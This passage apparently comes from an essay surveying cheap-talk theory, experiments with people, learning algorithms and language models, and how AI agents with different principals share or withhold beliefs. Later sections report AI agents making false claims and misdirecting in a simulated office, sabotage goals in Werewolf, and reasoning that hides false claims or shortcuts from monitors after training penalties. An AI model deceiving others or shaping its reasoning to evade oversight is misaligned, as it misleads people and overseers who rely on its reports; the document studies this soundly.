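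B ended up at 1/2, so A's offer to bet seems to have persuaded B when A's words couldn't. But B can rely on the offer only if A would have withdrawn in state 3, and A has a reason to withdraw only if B might accept. If B always refuses, A risks no money by making the offer, so it is cheap talk again.

Suppose A also has an outside stake and gains 0.5 for each unit of increase in B's probability. In one equilibrium, A always offers to buy in states 1 and 2, and offers half the time in state 3. After an offer, B's probability is exactly 0.4, so B is indifferent and accepts half the time. In state 3, A's expected loss on the bet is 0.2, which equals its gain from raising B's probability from 0 to 0.4. The residual disagreement is 0.033, compared with 0.056 when A could only talk. B sometimes accepts because this is no longer a pure bet, since A is willing to lose money to influence what B believes.

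## Do people and language models talk as the theory predicts?

In the theory, speakers and listeners reason perfectly and expect each other to do the same. Real people and language models may not, and a mistake by either the speaker or the listener changes how much the listener learns. Economists have run the Crawford-Sobel game in laboratories since the 1990s, and researchers have recently run it with learning algorithms and language models.

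### How much do people reveal?

Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, had students play a version with five equally likely states, numbered 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The speaker saw the state and sent the listener a number, and the listener then chose an action from 1 to 9. The listener earned most by matching the state, while the speaker earned most if the action was above it by a bias of 0.5, 1.2, 2 or 4 (roughly 0.05, 0.12, 0.2 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1). Everyone knew the payoffs, and no two students met more than once.

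The table compares the results with the most informative equilibrium. The first four columns of figures are correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

| Bias | State and message, equilibrium | State and message, observed | State and action, equilibrium | State and action, observed | Listener's points, equilibrium | Listener's points, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
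| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 110.0 | 101.8 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 95.4 | 93.5 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 87.4 | 83.7 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.21 | 71.6 | 65.8 |

As the theory predicts, the students exchanged less information when their interests were further apart. But at the three larger biases, their messages revealed more than any equilibrium allows. Economists call this overcommunication. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* (Minozzi and Woon, 2025) treats it as a regular finding of 25 years of such experiments.

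The extra information helped the listeners little. At biases of 1.2 and 2, their actions followed the state less closely than in equilibrium, although the difference at 1.2 could be chance. At a bias of 4, they earned 65.8 points on average, less than the 71.6 they would have earned by ignoring every message and always choosing 5. The speakers earned 36.9 points, compared with 29.5 in equilibrium.

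Listeners did badly because speakers used different codes. When the bias was 4 and the message was "5", the state was 1 in 44% of cases and 5 in only 29%. Some speakers told the truth, while others saw a 1 and said "5" because that was the action they wanted. The average state behind a "5" was 3.25, so the message contained some information. But listeners who believed it chose 5 and those who subtracted the bias chose 1, and neither choice suited the mix of speakers.

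The listeners also made errors in a consistent direction. *A Laboratory Test of the No-Policy-Bias Implication of the Crawford-Sobel Game* reanalyses the same experiment and reports that the average action in every version differed from the one listeners would have chosen without any messages. If the listeners had been rational, the speakers could not have shifted their average estimate.

### Dislike of lying or limited reasoning?

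Overcommunication has two main explanations, which Lafky, Lai and Lim describe as complementary. One is that people may dislike lying enough to give up some money to avoid it, in which case their messages aren't purely cheap talk.

The other is that people reason only a few steps ahead. The simplest speaker tells the truth, and the simplest listener believes it. A slightly more sophisticated speaker expects to be believed and adds the bias to the state, and a slightly more sophisticated listener subtracts it. The next type of speaker adds the bias twice. If everyone reasoned this way indefinitely, the truthful starting point would no longer matter, but the messages of people who stop after a step or two still depend on it. Cai and Wang assigned about 75% of their subjects to one of these types. The types, with some random error added, reproduced the data fairly well.

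The many "5" messages from state 1 look more like the result of limited reasoning than of a dislike of lying, since those speakers lied by exactly the amount that would work on a trusting listener. *Cheap Talk Games*, a replication with Taiwanese subjects, also supports limited reasoning. Its subjects overcommunicated in a five-state game but came closer to equilibrium with three states. Having fewer states clearly makes the reasoning easier, but it isn't obvious why it would weaken a dislike of lying.

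The evidence is mixed on whether experience corrects limited reasoning. Cai and Wang found no clear trend over 31 rounds. In a game run by Minozzi and Woon (2016), two speakers with private preferences sent messages to the same listener, and exaggeration grew until communication broke down. They found that models of step-by-step reasoning or of learning explained this only in part. Both explanations of truth-telling are probably partly right, and either could apply to a given speaker.

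### When people can commit

Frechette (2017) presented an experiment, published in 2022 with Alessandro Lizzeri and Jacopo Perego, that varied how far speakers could commit to a plan for disclosing information and whether their messages were verifiable.

In theory, commitment leads a speaker like the prosecutor to reveal more if messages can be false, but less if they must be true. When messages must be true, silence normally reveals bad news, but a speaker who can commit to staying silent in some good cases too makes silence weaker evidence of bad news.

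The subjects moved in both predicted directions. They also gave better evidence to listeners who were harder to convince, as the prosecutor would to a judge with a higher threshold. But they conveyed less information than the theory predicts when messages could be false, and more when messages were verifiable. Designing a partly informative message is harder than telling the truth, and a speaker who sends too many false alarms loses the listener's trust altogether.

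### Algorithms that learn to talk

Simple learning algorithms lack the habits of honesty that people bring into the laboratory. Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, had two algorithms play the Crawford-Sobel game up to ten million times. There were six states, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and six messages that had no meaning at the start. Each algorithm kept a running estimate of the reward from each choice. It usually made the choice with the highest estimate but sometimes tried another, less often over time. Condorelli and Furlan ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 biases between 0 and 0.5.

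Most pairs of algorithms ended up at or very near an equilibrium, and larger biases led to less informative messages. For biases between 0.1 and 0.3, the pairs reached either the most informative equilibrium or the next one down. Above 0.3, babbling is the only equilibrium. Below 0.1, the states are far enough apart for complete honesty to be an equilibrium, but the algorithms found it only when the bias was almost zero. They came closer to the best equilibrium when they experimented for longer.

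These algorithms therefore reveal slightly less than the theory allows. Condorelli and Furlan say that people do the same, citing Cai and Wang, although the title of that paper uses the word "overcommunication". Both descriptions are defensible, because people's messages contained more information than in equilibrium but their listeners' actions mostly reflected less. The actions are the better guide to whether two agents end up with similar beliefs.

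A listener that adapts faster than the speaker can learn much more. In *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026), only the speaker is a learning algorithm. The listener always knows the speaker's current strategy and responds to it as well as possible. When the two have the same goals, the speaker learns to communicate from scratch, and in the main version of the model, any strategy it settles on achieves at least 98% of the possible benefit.

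A biased speaker never settles on a fixed strategy. It sends the same message for every state above some threshold. Below the threshold, its messages reveal the state almost exactly, but in each state it would do better by sending the message for the state just above. It gradually learns to do so, the listener reinterprets the messages, and the speaker starts exaggerating again. In the simulations, both sides always did better than in the best Crawford-Sobel equilibrium.

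A code like this can't be part of an equilibrium, because the speaker always has a reason to change it. But the listener only needs to know the code in use today. In Condorelli and Furlan's simulations, the listener didn't know the current code and had to learn it from its own payoffs while the speaker was changing it. Calvano and colleagues have in mind a platform such as Airbnb that gives pricing advice to many hosts. Together, the hosts may work out how the advice is biased before the algorithm changes, but a person who asks for advice only once can't.

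### Language models as biased advisors

The largest test of language models in this game is the 2026 benchmark by Hasani Balyani and colleagues, which collected 39,569 messages from eight models. They told each model the exact state (a number between 0 and 1) and how the payoffs worked, including the model's own bias, then asked it for one short message to the listener. Four of the models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. The other four were "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3.

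The benchmark scores each message by how much of the uncertainty about the state it removes, where babbling scores 0 and a message that identifies which of 20 equal bins contains the state scores 1. The averages below exclude Llama because 16% of its messages broke the required format.

| Bias | Best equilibrium | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
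| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models revealed less as their bias grew, but they always revealed far more than they would in equilibrium. They typically reported the true number plus their bias, rather than the true number itself. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of this sum, even though a third of the prompts told the model that accurate and honest communication was important. Prompts that instead told the model to maximise its own payoff produced almost the same behaviour.

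A listener who knows the bias can subtract it. At a bias of 0.12, the speaker's losses imply a residual disagreement of about 0.002, compared with 0.035 in the best equilibrium. Even a listener who knew only that the bias was equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.12 could subtract the average, leaving a disagreement of about 0.003.

This evidence is about how much information gets through, not how honest the speaker is. Nearly all the messages at a bias of 0.01 were false if taken literally. A speaker in the two-interval equilibrium could truthfully say "the state is between 0.26 and 1", but the listener would learn much less. Someone scoring the two speakers on truthfulness would rank the vague one higher. But a user who doesn't know about the bias and takes the stated number at face value ends up with the belief the speaker wanted. That user is better off with the vague speaker only if a rough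 answer is enough.

### Could the models have been strategic?

Hasani Balyani and colleagues also tested whether the models could produce the equilibrium intervals. They told each model that the solution divides the states into intervals, and how many there were, but not where the boundaries lay. Gemini 3.5 Flash then stated a correct interval in 84–99% of its messages, depending on the bias, GPT-5.5 in 65–80%, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 in 20–64%. The four models without reasoning almost never stated one.

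No model used the intervals without the hint. The reasoning models correctly gave both sides' preferred actions in 41 of 45 separate questions, so misunderstanding the payoffs doesn't seem to be the reason, at least for them.

The hint doesn't prove that a model worked out the boundaries itself, since their formula is well known and very likely appears in the training data. As a check, the researchers told the models to use more intervals than any equilibrium allows. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the instruction and stated a correct interval in 9–35% of its messages. GPT-5.5 did so in at most 2%, and instead sent labels such as "Interval 9", so it may only have been following instructions.

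The first version of the analysis reported only two intervals for GPT-5.5 at a bias of 0.01, although the model had stated the exact seven intervals in most of its messages. The program that decoded the messages had confused labels, endpoints and plain numbers. The researchers fixed the decoder and then checked the wording of the messages directly. The figures for correct intervals come from this direct check, so they don't depend on the decoder.

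The main limitation is that the listener was a statistical procedure fitted to the speaker's own messages and the true states behind them. It learned whatever code the speaker used, so the speaker gained nothing by being vague. With a bias of 0.12, the speaker's loss from using the two intervals is more than three times its loss from revealing the state. Accordingly, following the hint raised the models' losses in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias.

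Because the listener knows the code, the speaker is in effect committed to it, like the prosecutor whose test is public. A Crawford-Sobel speaker with commitment would reveal everything, so the models' near-complete revelation is close to what theory predicts for the game they were actually playing. But their prompts didn't describe the listener as knowing the code, so the models had no particular reason to expect this.

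The prompts described a listener who would read one message and act on it. Adding the bias works on a listener who believes the message, and Cai and Wang's more calculating speakers started the same way. The models never learned how the listener had responded, so they had no reason to exaggerate further. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the models would reveal if vagueness or further exaggeration benefited them.

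### Language models as persuaders

Two studies from 2025 put language models in situations where the speaker did benefit from influencing the listener. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) had seven models argue for 475 claims taken from online debates and similar sources. The listener was another model, Llama-3.1-8B, which rated its support for each claim from 1 to 7. DeepSeek-R1 was the most persuasive speaker, raising the rating by an average of 0.23 points with one message and 1.27 over three rounds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised it by 0.14 and 1.04, and GPT-4o by 0.06 and 0.62.

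Cheng and You then trained a small model by rewarding it for moving the listener. Its three-round gain rose from 0.21 to 0.38, and it also became more persuasive to Mistral-7B, a listener it hadn't trained against. So a speaker can learn to persuade from the listener's reactions alone, without any reward for accuracy.

It is unclear how much more accurate the listener's beliefs became, because the debates had no known true state to compare them with. A rational listener's average rating could rise a little without any change in its average belief, much as the prosecutor got more convictions. But DeepSeek-R1 moved Mistral-7B by 1.48 points with a single message, more than six times as far as it moved Llama on the same task. This difference suggests that the gains depend heavily on how readily the listener gives in. Cheng and You had 45 people review 149 of the conversations and concluded that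 Llama's changes of opinion were reasonable in direction and size, but they did not check Mistral's changes in this way.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Information Bargaining*, tested whether language models can find the theoretical solution when a speaker can commit. They gave five models 87 bargaining and persuasion problems, with 12 runs of each, and told them to be rational and self-interested. On the 62 problems with a known solution, the answers of the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 correlated with the theory at 0.89 and 0.85, compared with 0.28–0.49 for the three chat models.

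The two reasoning models then played longer persuasion games, in which the two sides first had to agree on how the speaker would disclose information. In one set of games with o3, the side that always made the proposals took 0.66 of a possible 0.67. When the sides took turns proposing, the one whose proposal succeeded averaged 0.49. Some of a persuader's power therefore comes from setting the terms first, and a listener who can make a counteroffer may get better information. The models had been instructed to be self-interested, so the results show what they can do but are weak evidence of how they would treat a user by default.

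### Talk between model agents

In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (September 2026), Lorè, Zhu and Heydari had pairs of language models play games in which each player chooses between two actions. They used four small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and four games, ranging from the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other, to one where both players' interests align. Each of the 19,200 pairs played ten rounds, and half of the pairs could send each other one sentence before each round.

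The models changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% with them. The messages also made them choose the cooperative action more often and earn more on average, even in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Much of the effect comes from two models, Qwen and Granite, which switched back and forth in over 90% of rounds without messages. Talk cut switching by 83 percentage points for Qwen and 74 for Granite, but by only 15 and 8 for the other two models, Gemma and Falcon. Talk made behaviour significantly less steady in five of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting.

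In these conversations, the agents discussed what they intended to do. Both saw the same payoffs and history, so neither had evidence that the other lacked. An agent that keeps its promises in such a game can still misreport a private estimate when it gains from the other's mistake. A test for such misreporting would have to give each model its own evidence about the same event and a stake in what the other believes, then compare their estimates after several rounds of talk.

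## Would AI agents with different preferences exchange what they believe?

AI agents increasingly deal with each other for people who want different things. For example, one agent may help a tenant find a flat while another negotiates for the landlord, and each knows things the other could use.

AI agents with different preferences could fail to exchange what they believe for different reasons. An agent may withhold its beliefs because it gains if the other is wrong. It may be willing to share them but unable to make the other believe it. Or it may have a duty to keep the secrets of its principal, the person it works for, even if both agents are honest and trust each other. Models of cheap talk and persuasion leave out this duty because the informed agent in them, like the car seller, owns its information and can do what it likes with it.

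The best evidence that agents could overcome these obstacles comes from theorems, most of which assume abilities that today's systems lack, while experiments with those systems are the best evidence that agents wouldn't overcome them.

### Alignment as agreement

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) treats aligning AI with human values as an agreement problem. N agents, some human and some AI, have to agree about M tasks. Each task has up to D possible states and an objective that scores each state from 0 to 1, for example by how harmless an answer is. The agents exchange their expected scores until, on every task, any two agents' scores are within ε of each other with probability greater than 1 − δ. The agents needn't start from a common prior; ν measures how far apart their priors are and is zero if they share one.

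The main results limit how much the agents have to say in the worst case:

| Setting | Bound, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Any way of communicating | At least MN² log(1/ε) bits |
| Agents first establish a common prior, and each bit changes beliefs only gradually | At least MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)) bits |
| Nayebi's algorithm, with unlimited computing power | At most MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages |
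| Agents with limited computing power, who estimate each other's views by sampling | Time that can grow exponentially with D |

Doubling the number of agents quadruples the lower bounds, because every pair has to agree. The number of states matters because agents without a common prior must first talk until their beliefs are consistent with one. After that, they can follow Aaronson's protocol.

Agents with limited computing power may take far longer. If two agents' priors differ by only one part in a million, they may need about a million samples before either sends a message. Nayebi also considers two agents that share a prior and need to agree only to within 1/2, with probability 1/2, but whose conversation must be hard to distinguish from one between perfect reasoners. For one protocol, the upper bound on the number of steps is then a 1 followed by about 19 trillion zeros, though agents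 may need fewer.

Nayebi concludes that developers should align AI systems to a small set of values and concentrate on the situations that matter most for safety, since they can't cover everything.

None of these bounds covers uncooperative agents, because the agents in the model report their true expectations and have no stake in what the others believe. In an earlier version, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), Nayebi asks how long coordination takes once AI agents are proficient enough to collaborate with us. According to the 2026 paper, strategic misreporting "can only be harder". In a June 2026 talk, Nayebi gave the principle behind this, that we should avoid in practice anything already inefficient for ideal, cooperative agents.

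That is a fair use of the lower bounds, but the upper bounds don't apply when goals conflict. In the four-state example, no number of messages brings A and B to agreement once A gains from raising B's probability. Conflicting goals can therefore prevent agreement entirely, rather than just delay it.

Agreement in this sense also does not guarantee alignment. An AI agent may agree exactly with a person about how harmful an action would be and still take that action because its goals differ from the person's.

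*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel, Gupta and Roth, 2025) avoids much of the computation by replacing Bayesian reasoning with a weaker requirement, calibration. An agent is calibrated if the events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other percentages. The protocols also require this to hold within the cases where the other agent has just stated any particular number. According to Nayebi's comparison of frameworks, they work without a common prior and for agents with limited computing power. If a model and a person meet the calibration requirement over many cases and take turns stating their predictions, they reach agreement about as fast as Aaronson's honest Bayesians.

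A listener can check a speaker's calibration against a record of past cases, so this approach helps speakers be believed. But it doesn't force them to reveal what they know. If a speaker waits for the listener's calibrated prediction and repeats it, the speaker is also calibrated and the two agree at once, but the listener learns nothing.

### Can rival advisers make up for bad motives?

Competition can give an adviser a reason to share information it would otherwise withhold. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) considers a user who consults several AI advisers, none of which need share the user's goals. As in Bayesian persuasion, the advisers commit in advance to how they will inform the user. The key condition is that the user's utility lies, at least approximately, in the convex hull of the advisers' utilities, which roughly means that some weighted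 average of the advisers' payoffs matches the user's.

Suppose a user is choosing between laptops X and Y, which are equally likely to be the better one for her. Her payoff is 1 if she buys the better laptop and 0 otherwise. One adviser gets the same payoff as her, plus a commission of 2 if she buys X. The other gets the same payoff as her, plus a commission of 2 if she buys Y. The average of the advisers' payoffs is always her payoff plus 1, and the constant doesn't matter, so the condition holds even though both advisers care more about their commission than about her.

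If she consults only the adviser for X, it does best to reveal nothing. Assuming that she buys X when she is indifferent, the adviser gets 2.5 on average by staying silent, compared with 2 if it revealed which laptop was better. Without that information, she makes the right choice half the time. If she also consults the adviser for Y, that adviser would get only 0.5 if both stayed silent, but 2 if it revealed the truth, so it does.

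The same reasoning works more generally if each adviser alone can tell the user everything she needs. Whenever she is making avoidable mistakes, full disclosure would raise her payoff and therefore the weighted average of the advisers' payoffs, so at least one adviser would gain by disclosing. In every equilibrium, then, she does at least as well as she would with an adviser who shared her goals. The rival informants in Milgrom and Roberts's model protected a naive buyer in a similar way, but that protection required proof rather than commitment.

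The condition isn't always necessary. A prosecutor who wants a conviction and a defence lawyer who wants an acquittal don't care about the truth, so no weighted average of their payoffs matches the judge's. But if both could commission public tests, the judge would still learn the truth. As long as the defendant's guilt remained uncertain, the side about to lose the verdict would gain by commissioning a test to settle the question.

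Competition fails if the advisers are all biased in the same direction, however many there are. If both earned their commission on X, no average of their payoffs would match the user's, and both would stay silent. This is a concern for AI advisers because several may come from the same company or have learned from similar data.

### Programs that disclose only to each other

Unlike people, AI agents may be able to show each other how they make decisions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose each player submits a program that reads the other program's code, cooperates if it is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. The two programs then cooperate, and neither player gains by switching to a different program, because the other player's program would then defect.

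*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends this idea to private information. Each agent chooses a device that reads the other agents' devices and then decides what to disclose and how to act. An agent can withhold its information but can't fake it. If everyone uses the agreed device, they all disclose everything and carry out an agreed plan. If one agent uses a different device, the others tell it nothing and punish it.

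An example adapted from Slantchev and Tarar illustrates why disclosure has to be conditional. Country 2 has a strong army, but Country 1 thinks it is probably weak. Country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors would also learn where its weak point is.

For example, suppose Country 2 would win a war with probability 0.7 and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. Country 1 makes a low offer, Country 2 refuses it, and they fight, which gives Country 2 an expected 0.6. If Country 2 admitted inspectors first, Country 1 would offer 0.6 but would also make a sneak attack on the weak point, and Country 2 would lose, say, 0.2. Unravelling fails here because the inspection that would prove Country 2's strength would also reveal its weak point, so Country 2 keeps the inspectors out.

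Conditional devices let Country 2 make admitting the inspectors conditional on Country 1's device committing it to offer 0.7 and leave the weak point alone. Country 1 then keeps 0.3 instead of the 0.2 it could expect from a war with a strong opponent, and both sides do better.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that agents can reach an outcome in equilibrium exactly when it meets two conditions:

- Some plan of action, which may depend on everyone's private information, produces the outcome.
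- Every agent, whatever it privately knows, expects at least as much as it could get if the others punished it while keeping their own information from it.

These outcomes include the efficient ones, where nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. A mediator in the Crawford-Sobel model can achieve less because it must leave the speaker no incentive to misreport. That restriction doesn't apply here because the disclosure can't be false.

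The theorem also assumes a common prior and a source of randomness that all agents can see. It allows many outcomes, some of them inefficient, so the agents still have to settle on the same plan.

Devices that require an exact match are fragile, since two programs that would behave identically but are worded differently would punish each other. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also design a program that simulates the other program and responds to what it does. Two programs that simulated each other without limit would never finish, so with a small probability ε, each discloses and cooperates without checking. Another program can exploit this, but its gain is at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the highest payoff in the game, or about 2% of that payoff when ε = 0.01.

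An agent still has to prove that the code it shows is the code it runs, and anyone who reads the code may find the private information in it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of the agents in a secure box, where they can inspect each other but report only their decisions. If a copy tried to send out anything that another agent had refused to disclose, the box would delete its contents. They add that independently trained neural networks may not understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) similarly objects that revealing source code may be impractical and that the agents' commitments may be incompatible.

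DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that today's institutions and AI systems lack the transparency and commitment the theory requires. Their result is therefore good evidence that conflicting goals needn't prevent disclosure in principle, but it doesn't predict what agents will do.

Agents that deal with each other repeatedly can exchange information without reading each other's code, but only if each expects to need the other again. In *Strategic Information Exchange* (2010), two players share information in small amounts over repeated interactions. After an initial round of truthful reports, each can work out how much the other loses by acting against its own interest, and discloses more information to make up for that loss.

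### What agents say when someone asks for a reason

In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue that private information arises naturally when one AI agent delegates work to others. Each agent has read different material, a supervisor can't predict an agent's behavior from its parameters, and an agent's explanation may differ from the reasoning that led to its decision. They note that private information does no harm as long as the agents report truthfully and share the supervisor's goals. Agents that work for different people often don't share goals.

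In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) tested such delegates in a simulated company. Four employees let their personal agents divide up the team's work. Two data scientists, Alice and Carol, must take different tasks, one of which means working with a colleague called Bob. Both have told friends in private messages that they avoid Bob because of past harassment. Their agents can read these messages, but the standard instructions forbid the agents to reveal or hint at anything private. Another agent keeps asking what the real obstacle is when someone refuses a task.

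An agent that wants to spare its employee from working with Bob can't be honest, keep the secret and complete the task all at once unless the other data scientist's agent concedes. It can still avoid deceiving anyone by declining to explain or by accepting the task with Bob.

Taraz and colleagues found that most agents were deceptive when they ran seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, ten times each. Two of the agents in each run represented Alice and Carol. Of these 140 agents, 135 tried to avoid Bob. Of those 135, 41 made false claims, usually about how well their employee suited the other task, and 66 others presented a true consideration as their real reason when it wasn't. The remaining 28 did neither, mostly because they declined to explain. The agents reached a valid division of the work in only 16 of the 70 runs.

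The models differed a good deal. Of 20 agents running Claude Opus 5, four made false claims and 11 misdirected. GPT-5.6 Sol made no deceptive statement in 11 of 20 cases. But when Alice's agent had a convenient excuse, a movable appointment at the time of Bob's meeting, GPT-5.6 Sol presented the appointment as fixed in eight of ten runs. Without a reason to avoid Bob, agents usually tried to move the appointment.

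Taraz and colleagues also varied the confidentiality instructions, which helps to separate unwillingness from duty.

| Confidentiality instruction | Revealed the wish to avoid Bob | Made false claims | Misdirected | Did not deceive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 21% | 38% | 38% |
| Standard | 29% | 29% | 47% | 20% |
| Strong and specific | 1% | 28% | 41% | 21% |

When nobody told them to keep the secret, 71% of agents revealed it, so the instruction explains the silence more than any general reluctance to tell. But unwillingness also plays a part, since 59% gave false or misleading reasons even without the instruction. At least 30% must have both revealed the secret and given such reasons.

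The instructions made agents more discreet and somewhat less honest. An agent that must keep a secret can do so by saying nothing, but the pressure to give reasons tempts it to give a false one.

As in the four-state example, deception also hurts honest agents, because listeners must discount true explanations that sound like the false ones.

Knowing the truth doesn't remove the conflict either. In a separate set of runs, Alice and Carol had already told each other that they both avoided Bob. In 105 of these runs, Alice's agent read that conversation and then wrote to Carol's agent. It made a cooperative gesture in 74, but in 26 it simply pushed for Carol to take the task with Bob.

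Taraz and colleagues show that agents may mislead each other in routine office work without being told to deceive. Their results all come from one scenario, and they don't claim that the rates apply elsewhere. The agents weren't estimating a probability, so the study doesn't measure residual disagreement.

### Training agents to keep quiet

In a negotiation, a principal may want an agent that tells the other side less. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Loyal Agents* that training a model to be helpful and honest doesn't teach it when to withhold information. In their rental negotiations, GPT-5.5 revealed a user's budget and lease constraints to the other side.

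They train models to protect such information. The agent answers an opponent, another language model that can't see the principal's private record and tries to reconstruct the private facts from the answer. The agent's reward is the usefulness of the answer, between 0 and 1, minus half its leakage, which is the share of the private facts that the opponent can recover, weighted by how harmful each fact is.

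Suppose a tenant wants to protect her maximum rent (weight 3), her moving deadline (weight 2) and her fondness for the street (weight 1). If an answer reveals the deadline (recoverability 1), hints at the maximum rent (0.33) and reveals nothing about her fondness for the street (0), its leakage is (3 × 0.33 + 2 × 1)/6, or about 0.5. If its usefulness is 0.67, the reward is about 0.42.

The trained models with 8 billion parameters leaked 31–44 percentage points less per answer in single exchanges, and their usefulness rose by up to 11 points, so the agent could protect its principal and still be useful.

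Huang and colleagues also train the agent as a listener. They reward it for choosing the option supported by evidence the principal has authorised, whatever else the other side adds. This raised the accuracy of decisions by up to 29 points. The reward doesn't depend on whether the other side's claims are true. In the training examples, the manipulative additions contain no valid information, so ignoring them is correct. But a real landlord's agent may say something true and useful that the principal hasn't authorised as evidence.

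If two agents with this training met, each would reveal little and give little weight to what the other said. This is close to babbling, but the agents would have learned to do it before they met, however much or little their principals' interests conflicted. So even two principals whose interests largely coincided could lose a deal.

The opponent in the training didn't learn, but a real counterpart could learn to treat silence as evidence, as buyers do when a seller shows no certificate. An agent that withholds only unfavourable facts would then reveal them by staying silent.

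### Could someone read the reasoning instead?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. If an agent's messages are unreliable, its reasoning might reveal what it actually believes.

In *Even More Deception*, Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues (2026) secretly changed one player's goal in Werewolf, a game in which six players on the village side try to identify two hidden werewolves by discussion and voting. They told the player either to care only about its own survival or to help the other side, and ran 30 games for each combination of model, role and goal.

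When every player kept its normal goal, the village side won about 71% of the games. One village player who cared only about surviving lowered the win rate by about 14% on average, although in most settings the drop could have been due to chance. A saboteur in any village role lowered the win rate significantly. The players with changed goals also shared less. The Seer, who can find out other players' roles, normally revealed its own role or a result in 53% of its statements. This fell to 37% when its goal was survival and 45% when its goal was sabotage.

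Differences like these show up over many games but are hard to spot in a single conversation. Fauchard and colleagues found that each goal produced a distinct kind of private reasoning, though a selfish werewolf's reasoning was hard to tell from a normal werewolf's. The public statements hardly differed. So someone reading the private reasoning could often have recognised a changed goal that the other players couldn't detect from the discussion.

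The reasoning in *Trilemma* was less revealing. Of the 41 agents that made false claims, 20 first acknowledged in their reasoning that the claim was false. The other 21 didn't, although each had read the fact that contradicted its claim. A monitor that looked only for admissions would have missed about half of the false claims.

In 18 of the 20 cases where the agent admitted doubt, it argued the doubt away before sending the message, and in 12 it ended up treating the false claim as true. Cowen and Hanson describe a similar case, a salesman who persuades better because he believes in his product. By the time such an agent sends its report, its reasoning may contain the same error.

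Telling the agents never to lie on Alice's behalf didn't reduce false claims. With this instruction, 30 of 100 agents made them, compared with 28 without it. The number who did so without acknowledging it rose from 9 to 16. Taraz and colleagues call this a small effect, but the instruction seems to have changed the agents' reasoning more than their behaviour.

Training can have a similar effect. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) described a training run that penalised shortcuts in a model's written reasoning. The model then mentioned shortcuts less often, but this didn't show that it took fewer.

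The theory of cheap talk explains why penalizing an agent for using certain words in its reasoning can make that reasoning less informative. Written reasoning is informative as long as the agent gains nothing from what a reader concludes. The penalty gives the agent a stake in the reader's conclusion, so it may shape its reasoning as it would any other report. The Werewolf players had no such stake because the other players couldn't see their reasoning.

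A developer can read an agent's reasoning to look for hidden goals, as long as training doesn't reward the agent for looking innocent. But agents with different principals can't easily read each other's reasoning instead of exchanging reports. Developers of closed models often don't release the full reasoning, and it may contain secrets that a principal wants to protect. If the landlord's agent could read the reasoning of the tenant's agent, for example, it would learn the tenant's maximum rent.

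### When an honest probability gives away a secret

Paying an agent for accuracy can make it willing to share what it believes, and proof can make others believe it, but neither helps much when the agent has a duty of secrecy. If a tenant has told her agent not to reveal her maximum rent, the agent shouldn't reveal it unless she permits it, no matter how much someone pays for accuracy or how easily the agent could prove the figure.

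The agents in Aumann's theorem exchange probabilities and not the facts behind them, but the probabilities can still reveal such secrets. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that an exact probability nearly always reveals everything its speaker knows. Suppose someone asks Alice's agent how likely she is to accept a task with each of her colleagues, and it honestly answers 5% for Bob and 95% for everyone else. Bob can work out that she avoids him, even though the agent said nothing about harassment.

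The agents in *Trilemma* made a similar mistake. Before posting a message, they tended to check whether it named Bob or an incident, but not what a reader could infer from it. Some wrote in a channel that Bob reads that "the pairing" on the task was the obstacle.

A principal can allow her agent to answer a narrower question. Suppose the landlord won't accept less than 1,400 a month, and the tenant's maximum is equally likely to be anything from 1,000 to 2,000. The two agents could enter their figures into a secure box that reports only whether a deal is possible. If the result is yes, both agents know that a deal is possible, and their posteriors for that event are equal and common knowledge. The landlord's agent has also learned that the tenant's maximum is at least 1,400, so its estimate of that maximum rises from 1,500 to 1,700. If the tenant's maximum is 1,450, the two agents' estimates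 of it still differ by 250.
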